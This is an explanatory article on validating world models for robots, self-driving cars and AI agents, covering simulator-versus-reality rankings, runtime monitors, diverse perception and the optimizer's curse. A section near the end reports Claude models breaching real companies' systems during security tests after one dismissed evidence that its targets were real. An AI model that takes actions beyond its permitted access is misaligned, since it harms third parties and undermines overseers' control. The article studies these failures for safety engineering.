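A log records only what followed the action that was actually taken. Replaying it is an open-loop test, because the policy's choices don't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change the scene, and the policy must respond to the result. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that common open-loop scores, such as the distance between the planned and recorded paths, had almost no correlation with how well planners performed in closed-loop simulation.

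A learned simulator has to fill in what the log leaves out, so testers need to check whether it does so correctly. They can run the same actions in the model and in reality and compare the results. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) reports that the generated video reproduced the movements of a robot's arm well, but that realistic contact with objects remained difficult.

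Failed actions are an especially revealing test. *DreamTrue* (2026) ran 240 action sequences from four robot policies in learned models and compared the outcomes with those in a conventional simulator, where a failed grasp does no harm. The baseline learned models often showed the task completed after a failed grasp. A line fitted to their results put the apparent success rate at 0.919 times the true rate plus 0.087, so a policy that never succeeded would appear to succeed about 9 percent of the time. The paper's new model, trained further on how outcomes change with the action, reduced the average error from 12.9 percentage points to 7.1.

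*Beyond Simulation* (2025) found a related fault in existing traffic models, a bias toward scenes in which the model controls every vehicle. But when engineers test a driving policy, the policy controls one of the cars, so the model must simulate how the other vehicles respond to a car it doesn't control.

### Agreement between simulated and real results

Since nobody can check every possible response, engineers often check the simulator's verdicts instead. They run several policies both in the simulator and in reality, then see whether the same ones come out ahead. Rank correlation measures this agreement. Spearman's version, when there are no ties, is

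ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of policies and d is the difference between a policy's rank in the simulator and its rank in reality. A value of 1 means that the order is the same, and −1 means that it is reversed.

Here are invented results for five policies that control a robot arm:

| Policy | Real success rate | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 82% |
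| B | 80% | 52% | 85% |
| C | 70% | 45% | 72% |
| D | 60% | 36% | 58% |
| E | 50% | 30% | 51% |
| Rank correlation with reality | | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Average error | | 25.4 points | 3.6 points |

Which simulator is better depends on the context of use. Simulator X's estimated success rates are all off by at least 20 points, but it ranks all five policies correctly. Simulator Y's estimates are much closer on average, but it ranks policy B first, so a team that relied on it would choose a policy that fails twice as often as policy A. If the team instead wanted to know whether A succeeds at least 75% of the time, Y would give the right answer and X the wrong one.

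Most studies also report Pearson's correlation, r, which measures how close the relationship between simulated and real rates is to a straight line. It is no better at detecting a constant shift, so simulator X would score 0.999. Another measure, the mean maximum rank violation, accounts for how much ranking errors matter. For each policy, testers find the largest difference in real rates between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then average these differences. Y scores 0.04, because A and B each have a violation of 10 points and the others have none.

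*World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) explains how a simulator like X can work. If S is the real success rate, Ŝ the simulated one and b the simulator's bias for a given policy, then

Ŝ(A) − Ŝ(B) = [S(A) − S(B)] + [b(A) − b(B)]

Only the difference between the biases affects the ranking. A's real lead over B is 10 points. In simulator X, the biases for A and B are −30 and −28, which nearly cancel, so A still leads by 8. In simulator Y, they are −8 and +5, so B leads by 3. Biases should cancel more often between two versions of one policy than between policies that act very differently. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states.

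### What tests of robots and cars have found

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025), reports one of the larger comparisons between a learned world model and reality. The team adapted Veo 2, a video generator, to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show after each movement. They then ran eight versions of a robot policy in this simulator on five tasks, such as putting grapes into a particular compartment of a box, and compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials. In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates.

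The team also edited the scenes to add a colored cloth, a small or large toy, or an unfamiliar object to pick up. For the policy that did best in familiar scenes, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would matter least and the unfamiliar object most (r = 0.86 across the four changes). All policies did badly with unfamiliar objects, which made the policies harder to tell apart. The simulator handled contact with small objects poorly, and in one rollout a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Episodes lasted only eight seconds, and people had to judge the videos.

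Other learned simulators err in the opposite direction. Both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks too easy for the policies. The comparison was small, with three policies, three tasks and five real trials for each combination. Even so, engineers can't assume that a learned simulator will underestimate how well a policy will perform.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the highest correlation with real robots (r = 0.983), but on an easier test. The test covered six policies on the same 90 sessions, or 540 evaluations in all. The model received the first image of each session and the actions the policy had taken, so the policies never had to react to the model's mistakes, as they would in a closed loop. Because this method requires the actions in advance, it cannot replace a trial of a policy that responds to what it sees.

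For driving, *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compares how six versions of a policy perform in a closed-loop simulator and in real vehicles. It reports the same ranking in both, with correlations of −0.88 for dangerous lane changes and −0.84 for braking too late. For negative correlations to fit that claim, a high score must presumably be good in one setting and bad in the other. The true agreement could also be weak, because with only six versions, the 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.88 is about 0.24 to 0.99 by the usual approximation.

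A high correlation can also hide an error among the best policies, which are the ones a team has to choose between. *PrimeSim* (2026) describes eight robot policies whose success rates in a conventional simulator ranged from 29.3 to 85.0 percent. A comparison model had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the simulator, but it underrated the three strongest policies. Their success rates in the simulator were 79, 82 and 85 percent, while the model gave them 67.0, 69.3 and 66.7, so the best policy came last of the three. PrimeSim's own model ranked all eight correctly, with an average error of 2.8 points. Both models were compared with the conventional simulator, so these figures do not show how well either matches a physical robot.

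Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, obtained much worse results. They compared seven learned models with a conventional simulator on 20 two-armed tasks, running each of five policies 50 times per task. The best model's success rates had an average correlation of 0.597 with the conventional simulator's, and two models had negative correlations. When the researchers ran the conventional simulator a second time, its two sets of results had a correlation of 0.942, so chance variation explains little of the disagreement.

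Zhang and colleagues also looked at where and why policies failed. In a task that required arranging blocks by size, a policy failed while grasping the small block in 66 percent of reference runs and while placing it in 16 percent. One learned model predicted 6 percent and 46 percent, respectively, so an engineer who used it to improve the policy would have worked on the wrong skill. In another task, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100 percent to zero. Four of the learned models predicted a rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 points. Across 60 such pairs of scenes, the models understated the change in 95.2 percent of comparisons.

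This is a serious problem for safety testing because it makes policies look less sensitive to their surroundings than they are. Zhang and colleagues chose scenes where a small change mattered a great deal, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary scenes. Their correlations are also hard to compare with those of the other studies, because they calculated them task by task, while several of the others pooled tasks, which averages out many errors. Policies that differ widely in skill, like those in PrimeSim, are also easier to rank than nearly equal versions.

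All of these figures depend on judging whether a simulated attempt succeeded. Engineers would like to automate this with models that interpret images, but *RoboWorld* (2026) shows such a model giving success or near-success scores to videos in which almost nothing in the scene had changed. *RLVR-World* (2025) tried automatic judging, found it unreliable and used people instead. With human judges, its video models estimated real success rates more accurately than hand-built simulators did on six tasks with drawers. An automatic judge must therefore be validated too, because its errors can make a faulty simulator look accurate.

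On this evidence, learned simulators can help a team discard weak policies before using real robots. The evidence is too limited to justify approving a policy based on its success rate in simulation, or relying on the simulation to identify why a policy failed.

### World models that nobody designed

A network that learns only to predict the next item in a sequence, such as a word or a turn, may develop a world model even if it has no separate part called one. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) argues that predicting the next item across enough varied data may lead a network to learn how actions change the world. It cites Othello-GPT, a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, whose internal values contain information about the board. If such a network chooses an autonomous system's actions, its implicit model is the system model and also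 needs validation.

Checking a learned world model's next prediction is a weak way to validate it. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game like Connect Four with 1,000 rows and seven columns. A program that picks a column at random contains no information about the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99 percent of positions because columns are rarely full.

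"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes two stricter tests. The compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The distinction test checks whether, after two sequences that lead to different states, the network allows the continuations that tell those states apart. The paper applies both tests to networks trained on directions between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan.

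The network trained on shortest routes did very well by ordinary standards. Nearly all its next turns were legal, and 97 percent of its routes were the shortest possible. Yet it scored only 0.10 out of 1 on compression and found only 20 percent of the continuations that distinguish one state from another. A second network, trained on random routes, found all of them but scored only 0.50 on compression. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from this network's directions contained streets with impossible orientations and streets that would have to pass over others.

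The practical effect appeared when the researchers forced detours by randomly replacing some of the network's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. With detours at 1 percent of turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99 to 66 percent, and at 10 percent of turns it fell to 6 percent. The random-route network still produced 93 percent valid routes when half the turns were detours, because its training data included many poor routes and wrong turns were therefore less unusual. The result was similar in Othello, where a network trained on artificial games did well on both tests and one trained on championship games did badly.

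Language models showed the same gap on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression. GPT-4 is an old model, so its score is weak evidence about current ones.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to worlds without a limited set of states. They trained a network on simulated orbits until its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position (an R² above 0.9999). Then they trained it further on a few examples of gravitational force, which should have been enough for it to predict the rest if it had learned Newton's laws. Its force predictions were poor, and the formulas that best described them were nonsensical and differed from one sample of solar systems to the next.

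A smaller trial with the language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave mostly poor results. However, it covered only five solar systems, and the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, so the models had to recognize the law without being asked for it.

Liu and colleagues replied in 2026 that the fault lay partly in how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise during training and varied how many past positions the network could use. When it could use the last 100, its internal values closely matched the shape of the planet's ellipse, as in Kepler's description of orbits. When it could use only the last two, its internal values matched Newton's gravitational force with an R² of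 about 0.999. The version with the longer history was more accurate over many steps.

This reply shows that the earlier failure was not inevitable, but it doesn't show whether the new networks would pass the earlier test. Liu and colleagues looked for quantities they could read from a network's internal values, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network used what it had learned on a new task. A quantity can be readable without affecting the output. Liu and colleagues' method also requires engineers to know which quantity to look for, which is easier when modeling the motion of planets than the behavior of pedestrians.

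The difference between the two kinds of orbit model matters for a system that acts. A model that extends an ellipse predicts a drifting spacecraft's path very well, but the spacecraft leaves that ellipse once it fires its engine. A model based on forces can include the engine's thrust.

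## How can a system tell that its model has stopped being right?

Designers know in advance that a spacecraft will leave its ellipse when it fires its engine, but most models go wrong less predictably. A sound validation report can become out of date because a new school opens beside the crossing, the brakes weaken, or a camera slips slightly in its mount, so that every pedestrian appears a little to the left of where they are. A system's own actions can also change its surroundings. If people learn that driverless cars always brake for them, more of them will step into the road. Leahy and colleagues say that unanticipated conditions are a particular problem when the environment changes over time or the system itself changes it.

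Safety standards don't deal well with models that become wrong during operation. Current standards call for engineers to specify and verify a system's behavior completely before it operates (Rueß and Burton, *Safe AI*, 2022). According to Fisher, Collins and colleagues (*Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, 2018), certification often assumes a finite set of hazards that engineers can identify beforehand and that won't change during the system's life. They propose that the system keep checking whether it is still within its certified bounds, using a description of its own parts and how they should behave. If a sensor should report 20 times a second and the rate drops to 10, the system can treat the sensor as faulty and rely on others. A sensor that reports on time but has lost its calibration is harder to catch, because the system also needs a description of what the data should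 look like.

### Comparing each prediction with the next observation

The system can predict each measurement before it arrives. Engineers call the difference between the measurement and the prediction the innovation. An innovation of half a meter may be normal or alarming, depending on the prediction's stated precision.

A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects, provides both the prediction and its claimed precision. It keeps an estimate of quantities such as a pedestrian's position and speed, predicts their values at the next time step, and then moves the estimate toward the new measurement. The more certain the measurement is compared with the prediction, the further the estimate moves. Engineers check the filter with the normalized innovation squared, or NIS:

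NIS = eᵀ S⁻¹ e

Here e is the innovation and S is the filter's covariance for it, a matrix of how much each part of the innovation should vary and how the parts should vary together. If the parts don't vary together, the formula divides each error by its expected standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. *Kalman Filter Tuning with Bayesian Optimization* (2019) explains that if the filter's assumptions hold and the errors are normally distributed, the NIS follows a chi-square distribution. Its average is then the number of quantities measured.

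Suppose the car's filter tracks a pedestrian's position along the road and across it, with expected standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.2 meters. The next measurement is off by 0.6 meters along the road and 0.5 meters across it:

NIS = (0.6/0.3)² + (0.5/0.2)² = 4 + 6.25 = 10.25

With two measured quantities, the NIS should average 2 and exceed 9.21 only 1 percent of the time, so a monitor with its limit at 9.21 would raise an alarm at a value of 10.25. But a perfectly good filter would produce a value at least that high about once in 170 predictions, which is about every 17 seconds at ten predictions a second.

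| Limit on the NIS | False alarms | Smallest error across the road that raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 9.21 | 360 per hour | 0.6 meters |
| 13.8 | 36 per hour | 0.7 meters |
| 34.8 | 1 per 1,000 hours | 1.2 meters |

The last column is for the case with no error along the road. At the strictest limit, the monitor would probably not raise an alarm when a pedestrian first walked off the curb, because a person covers only about 15 centimeters in a tenth of a second.

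Engineers can get fewer false alarms and still catch small faults by adding up the NIS over time. Over five seconds, the 50 values from a good filter should add up to about 100 and exceed 149 only once in a thousand such periods, or less than once an hour. If the real errors are 1.5 times as large as the filter predicts, the values add up to about 225, so a monitor with its limit at 149 catches the fault in over 99 percent of five-second periods. A check on single values with the same rate of false alarms would catch it in only about a third of them. These figures assume that successive errors are independent. Summing delays detection, however, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 70 meters in five seconds.

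An unusually low total is also a warning. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes a two-sided test, in which a high average means the filter is overconfident and a low average means it is underconfident. An underconfident filter could make the car brake for people who are nowhere near its path.

Many trackers discard measurements with a high NIS as outliers. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that this changes the distribution of the remaining measurements, so engineers can no longer judge them by the usual chi-square values. Suppose the tracker discards every measurement with a NIS above 5.99, which a good filter exceeds 5 percent of the time. The filter with errors 1.5 times too large has an average NIS of 4.5 over all measurements, but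 only about 2.3 over the accepted ones, close to the textbook value of 2. The share of discarded measurements shows the problem more clearly, because it rises from 5 percent to 26. Some of the discarded measurements may also be the first sign of a pedestrian changing direction.

All these checks depend on frequent measurements. A forecast of whether a pedestrian will step out gives only one result per encounter, and the result is nearly always the same. Suppose the probability p that a pedestrian steps out is 0.003 at a quiet crossing, and the car is right to drive on, until a school opens and p doubles to 0.006. By the formula used in the roadside study, engineers would need about 2,700 encounters for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. During that time, about 16 people would step out in front of cars that don't brake. Rushby says more generally that model validation through real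 driving decisions may be "too infrequent and too late".

### Monitors derived from a proof

A high NIS shows that something is wrong but not whether the system is still safe. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) starts from a proof of safety based on a model of both the controller and the physical world. The proof applies only if the real system behaves like that model, so ModelPlex turns this condition into checks that run during operation.

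Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. The tank holds at most m liters and now contains x. A controller sets the flow f, which can range from draining 1 liter per second to adding 1, and it runs again within ε seconds. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the tank never overflows if the controller always chooses a flow that satisfies

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

The upper limit ensures that the water added before the controller runs again can't exceed the space left in the tank.

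The obvious monitor would raise an alarm when the level exceeds m, but by then the tank has overflowed. ModelPlex derives three monitors that react earlier:

- The controller monitor checks that the proof covers the chosen flow before the command reaches the valve. If it doesn't, a default action that engineers have proved safe replaces it, so the controller itself can be unverified software.
- The model monitor checks that the world behaved as modeled. After t seconds, the new level should be x + f × t, and t should be no more than ε.
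- The prediction monitor checks that the next level would still be safe if the real flow differed from the model by up to a stated amount. It is necessary because the model monitor can detect a deviation only after it has happened.

Suppose the tank holds 10 liters and contains 9.4, and the controller, which runs every second, chooses a flow of 0.5 liters per second. The controller monitor accepts this because the limit is 0.6. But if the real flow can exceed the chosen one by up to 0.2, the level could reach 10.1 liters, so the prediction monitor rejects the choice. A flow of 0.4 would pass. If the valve then let in 0.5 liters, the level would be 9.9 instead of 9.8. The model monitor would report a mismatch, although the tank would still be safe. Mitsch and Platzer treat frequent mismatches as a sign that engineers should revise the model.

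Readings from real sensors are unlikely to match the model exactly, so Mitsch and Platzer also make it allow for sensor error, clock drift and disturbances in the flow. Wider allowances have a drawback, as in the invalidation test for the car's brakes. Here, the controller must leave more space in the tank.

A theorem prover derives the monitors. It starts from the claim that some run of the model leads from one reading to the next, and simplifies that claim until only arithmetic remains. The system then checks whatever the prover couldn't prove in advance against real readings, so each passed check completes the proof for that step of the actual run. Mitsch and Platzer applied the method to models of cruise control, train control and a robot that avoids collisions. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extends the proofs to the executable controller and tests the result on ordinary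 robot hardware. Safety then depends on whether the model matches the physical environment, which the monitors check during operation.

The guarantee holds only if the world stays within the stated limit on deviation. Mitsch and Platzer say that no guarantee is possible if the real system can be arbitrarily far from the model. Somebody has to choose the limit, and they may not learn from readings during operation that it was too small until the tank has overflowed. The monitors also depend on the sensor. If it always reads 0.5 liters too low and the engineers haven't allowed for this, every change in the level will match the model, and the monitors will raise no alarm while the tank overflows.

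### Validating the model while building it

A self-driving car has to model a whole street instead of one water level, and it depends on machine learning to interpret its cameras. Usually the software turns the sensor data into a list of objects, which becomes the model. Jha and colleagues propose that the software instead use its current model to predict what each sensor will report next, and that the sensor's software return the difference between the prediction and the reading. If the difference is small, the software makes a small correction to the model. A large difference, which they call a surprise, could mean a sensor fault, a flaw in the model or an unexpected event, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road.

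Rushby argues that it makes no sense to separate validating such a model from building it, because the same errors are used to correct the model and to test it. He compares this to science, where researchers use a hypothesis to predict observations and a large enough error refutes it.

Jha and colleagues suggest keeping several candidate models at once. For example, one could treat an object as a bicycle and another as a pedestrian. Bicycles generally move with the traffic and pedestrians across it, so the two models would predict different positions, and the software would favor the one whose predictions had the smaller error. This approach might have helped in the Uber crash, where the software stopped using the woman's earlier positions each time it changed how it classified her.

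A slower layer of software would decide how to respond to a surprise. If one sensor's readings briefly conflict with the model, the system can ignore them for a few frames, but if many sensors' readings do, the model is probably wrong and needs revision. The system can also move the car, for instance into the shade of a truck when the sun dazzles its cameras. To reduce future surprises, the layer can add "ghosts" to the model, such as a vehicle that might be hidden behind a truck, so the car leaves room for it.

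Jha and colleagues claim that this layer can only make the model more cautious. That is true of ghosts, but another of their examples seems to contradict it. A camera on a freeway detects a bicycle that is really a picture on the back of a van, and the layer rejects the detection because bicycles aren't allowed there. If a real cyclist rode onto the freeway, the same reasoning could remove them from the model.

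The 2020 proposal relied on argument rather than measurement, because it included no case study. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) presents the approach as one possible way to argue that a system interprets its surroundings accurately, without requiring any single sensor to reach a level of performance that may be unattainable. *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (2022) adds that ambiguous or novel inputs, as well as surprise, should trigger slower reasoning.

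### The red cars

Prediction errors can't reveal something that perception always misses. Jha and colleagues imagine a perception system that is blind to red cars. It reports no red cars, so the model contains none and predicts none, and the next frame appears to confirm the prediction. There is no error until the autonomous car hits a red one. Rushby points out that an error may occur earlier if another vehicle pulls in on the far side of the red car and unexpectedly disappears from view, but this depends on another vehicle happening to be there.

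Jha and colleagues would look for such blind spots before deployment by showing the perception software a simulated world and comparing the model it builds with that world. They think a few million simulated miles could provide reasonable assurance. But this test can find a blind spot only if the simulator contains what the software fails to detect. The "red cars" in Rushby's example stand for some unidentified aspect of reality, which engineers may not know to include.

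Rushby's remedy is diverse perception. The car could run two perception systems that use the same sensors but have different network designs and training data. Both could feed one model, or one could build the main model while the other checks whether planned actions are safe. Another option is a specialized system that detects only hazards such as imminent collisions and causes a surprise when the main system has missed one.

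How much this helps depends on whether the two systems miss the same things. Suppose each misses one car in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss one car in a million. If the second system misses one in ten of the cars that the first misses, both will miss one car in 10,000, a hundred times as many. Jha and colleagues themselves warned in 2020 that engineers have no reason to assume that learned systems fail independently, and they put more trust in using different kinds of sensor. Different sensors seem the better remedy for red cars, since radar doesn't register color, while two camera systems trained on similar pictures might both miss them.

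### Outside the limits, or the wrong limits

When a monitor raises an alarm, someone still has to find out what caused it. A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed for, such as daylight, certain roads and a range of speeds. Leahy and colleagues say that methods are still needed to distinguish a system that has left its operating limits from one whose model doesn't represent those limits properly.

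If engineers designed the car for daylight and clear weather, fog puts it outside its limits. It should slow down or stop, and it can use the same model again when the fog lifts. If a school opens by the crossing, the car is still within its stated limits, but those limits leave out something that matters. Waiting won't help, and engineers must revise the model or the limits for every car that uses them. Both situations may produce the same kind of prediction errors.

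Out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data, would probably flag the fog. It might miss the school, because a child on a sunny sidewalk looks much like the children in the training data. Runtime monitors detect when a system no longer meets a requirement. Leahy and colleagues say neither method is designed to identify when a model has stopped reflecting the system or its environment. The self-certification that Fisher and colleagues propose has a similar gap, because it checks whether the system is within its certified bounds but not whether those bounds are right.

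Even a correct diagnosis doesn't determine what to do. A monitor can detect that a vehicle no longer slows down as quickly as it should, but Leahy and colleagues note that the monitor alone can't choose between braking earlier, stopping altogether and driving only in less hazardous conditions. They suggest that a system could reason about its own verification and warn its users when a change has weakened that verification. More ambitiously, the system could run new simulations or tests on itself, though engineers would then have to verify the software that does this.

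### Agents that mistook real systems for a test

A system may also receive evidence that its model is wrong and explain it away. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Anthropic had intended the tests to run in isolated, fictional environments. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs.

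The State of AI, a website that covered Anthropic's disclosure, reports that one model recognized early in its run that its planned action would be an attack if the internet it could reach was real. The model concluded that the environment was staged, partly because the system date was in 2026, and never reconsidered. When outside software reacted to what it had done, the model took the reaction as part of the test.

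Comparing predictions with observations does little to expose a false belief that the environment is staged. Almost anything can happen in a staged environment, so no observation refutes the belief. A brake model has the same problem if its limits are so wide that no recording could refute it.

However, the mistaken belief does not fully explain the model's conduct. The State of AI reports that Anthropic considers how far the model went unacceptable, whatever it believed. Paganini adds that the incidents involved three Claude models, and that each behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real.

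## Why does a valid model not guarantee good decisions?

A more accurate model doesn't always lead to better decisions. Suppose two cars approach the unmarked crossing, and the true probability that the pedestrian steps out is 0.006. One car uses Model A, which estimates the probability at 0.020, and the other uses Model B, which estimates it at 0.004. Model B's estimate is seven times closer to the truth and has better expected Brier and logarithmic scores. But braking is the right decision whenever the true probability exceeds 0.005, so the car with Model A correctly brakes and the car with Model B wrongly drives on. Over a thousand encounters, the car with Model B hits six people on average, and its expected total loss is 1,000 units higher than that of the car with Model A.

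Model A overstates the risk more than threefold, but this doesn't change what the car does. If engineers set a tolerance of 0.003 without considering the threshold, they would approve Model B and reject Model A. If they set a tolerance strict enough to guarantee the right decision, just under 0.001, they would reject both models, even though Model A works.

### A correct model with the wrong objective

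Suppose the car has the true probability, but someone set the penalty for a collision at 500 instead of 1,000. The car then calculates an expected penalty of 500 × 0.006, or 3 units, for driving on, compared with 5 for braking. It therefore drives on and hits six people in a thousand encounters, as it did with Model B. Model validation can't reveal the fault because the car's forecast is correct.

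Dixon (2026), in *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems*, uses the term utility-specification risk for the possibility that the objective in the software differs from the organization's real one. The software's version may leave out regulatory duties, reputation or tolerance for risk, for example. Dixon recommends validating a system's beliefs, forecasts, policy and objective separately, because a policy can be optimal for the wrong objective.

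Two faults can also cancel out. With the collision penalty at 500, the car brakes whenever its estimate exceeds 0.01, so a car with Model A still brakes. If engineers replace Model A with a perfectly accurate model, the car no longer brakes. A team that improves a model therefore needs to check the decisions again, even if every forecast is more accurate.

### How far a small error can spread

The crossing involves a single decision, but over a long series of decisions, small errors in the model can add up. The simulation lemma gives an upper bound on how much. Kearns and Singh published the original version in 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1 at each step.

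Suppose the system has the right rewards, but its transition probabilities have an L1 error of at most e in every state. The L1 error is the sum of the absolute differences between the modeled and true probabilities over all possible next states. For example, in Model B the pedestrian has a 0.004 chance of stepping out and a 0.996 chance of staying put. The true chances are 0.006 and 0.994, so the L1 error is 0.002 + 0.002 = 0.004.

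For a fixed policy, let V(s) be the real value of starting in state s and V̂(s) the value according to the model. Each is the reward now plus the discounted average value of the next state:

V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s, s′) V(s′)

V̂(s) = R(s) + γ Σ T̂(s, s′) V̂(s′)

Subtracting one from the other gives

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [T(s, s′) − T̂(s, s′)] V̂(s′) + γ Σ T(s, s′) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The sum containing T − T̂ is the error the model adds at this step. An L1 error of e shifts at most e/2 of the probability from some next states to others. At worst, that probability shifts between a state with value 0 and a state with the highest possible value. The highest possible value is 1/(1 − γ), the discounted total from a reward of 1 at every step forever. The error added at this step is therefore at most γe/(2(1 − γ)).

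The sum with V − V̂ is the error from all later steps. If D is the largest error in any state, this part is at most γD. Together,

D ≤ γe/(2(1 − γ)) + γD, so D ≤ γe/(2(1 − γ)²)

This limits how badly the system can misjudge one policy. Planning can lose twice as much, because the system may underrate the best policy by D, overrate a worse one by D, and so choose the worse one.

Here are the results for e = 0.01:

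| Discount factor γ | Highest possible value | Limit on misjudging one policy | Limit on loss from planning | Exact worst case for one policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.5 | 99 | 33.1 |

When γ is 0.9, rewards count for roughly the next 10 steps, and the limit is reassuring. Raising γ to 0.99 extends this to roughly 100 steps and makes the limit useless as a guarantee, because a policy could lose 99 of 100 units without exceeding it.

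The last column comes from a formula by Lobel and Parr:

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e/2))

They point out that the usual proof lets the model misplace another e/2 of the probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. Their own limit is exact because they found a case that reaches it. For example, a machine might earn 1 unit at every step forever, while the model gives it a 0.5 percent chance of breaking down permanently at each step. Each single-step prediction is nearly right, but with a discount factor γ of 0.99, the model values the machine at 67 instead of 100. The reverse error is equally large and more dangerous, because the model then leaves out a real risk of breakdown.

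These are worst cases. Real errors rarely all favor the same outcome, and a system that keeps observing and replanning can correct some of them. A large limit therefore means only that accuracy over one step can't rule out a large loss.

The lemma also requires the error to be below e in every state, including states where engineers have no data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives another version that uses the error on the collected data, but its limit has an extra term that depends on how much the policy under evaluation differs from the one that collected the data. When a system uses a model to improve its policy, the evidence for that model therefore weakens as the policy changes.

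### Why the chosen option tends to disappoint

Even when a model's errors average out across all options, they can be biased for the option a system chooses. Suppose a car compares ten routes that all take 30 minutes. Its estimates are right on average, with independent normal errors and a standard deviation of 2 minutes. The car takes the route with the lowest estimate, which is 26.9 minutes on average, but the trip takes 30.

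Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006, and Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces their figures in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Someone who picks the best-looking of three equally good options will overrate it by 0.85 standard deviations on average. This average rises to 1.54 with ten options, then grows more slowly, reaching about 3.2 for a planner that compares 1,000 options.

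The chosen option has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, while its true value is no higher. Its error, the estimate minus the true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error. The best option's error averages zero, so the chosen option's error averages at least zero.

When all the routes are equally fast, the only result is that the trip takes longer than the car estimated. The effect leads to worse choices when the system's estimates are less accurate for some options than for others. Suppose the car's estimate for its usual route is exactly right at 30 minutes, but its estimates for nine unfamiliar routes, which really take 32 minutes, have the same errors of 2 minutes. About 79 percent of the time, at least one unfamiliar route will look faster than the usual one, and the car will choose a slower route.

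The effect is smaller when the options differ more. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the decision-maker picks the best one 73 percent of the time. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their original paper raises the average disappointment in this case from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations. Errors that the estimates share also matter less. If a traffic jam the car doesn't know about delays all ten routes equally, every travel-time estimate is too low but the ranking stays the same.

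A model's forecasts may show no bias in a random sample but be consistently too favorable for the actions the system chooses. The improved robot model in *DreamTrue* overestimated success rates by only 0.42 percentage points overall, but was off by about 7 points in a typical case. A team that used such a model to pick the best of many policies could easily pick one whose success rate the model overestimated. Validation should therefore separately compare predicted and actual results for the actions the system chose.

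Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate toward what was plausible beforehand, moving noisier estimates further. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that this removes the bias completely only if the prior expectations are right. Another option is to choose with one set of estimates and predict the result with an independent set. The prediction is then right on average, but the car may still have chosen the slow route. Two models trained on the same driving logs may also share many errors, in which case the second estimate isn't independent.

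### When training exploits the model's mistakes

Training a policy inside a model makes the selection much stronger, because the training algorithm tries a huge number of policies and keeps the highest-scoring ones. If a mistake in the model can raise the score, the algorithm may well find a policy that exploits it. Researchers call this model exploitation.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) give a well-known example in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*. They trained a network on the video game Doom, in which monsters launch fireballs, to predict the next frame and whether the player would die. Then they trained a small controller to survive inside the network's version of the game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the controller learned to extinguish the fireballs, which is impossible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that a policy of this kind usually reaches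 states unlike the training data, where the model is wrong.

Making the network's predictions more random reduced the problem. The simulated fireballs then moved less predictably than those in the real game, which made the network's mistakes harder to exploit. Controllers that coped with the extra randomness generally did better in the real game too.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some policy above another that has a higher value in the real world. Model B is exploitable because it ranks driving on above braking. The paper proves that if policies can vary by arbitrarily small amounts, nearly every imperfect model is exploitable. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies in their real-world order, and cases where all policies have the same value. The result still holds if the system considers only policies that are close to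 the best.

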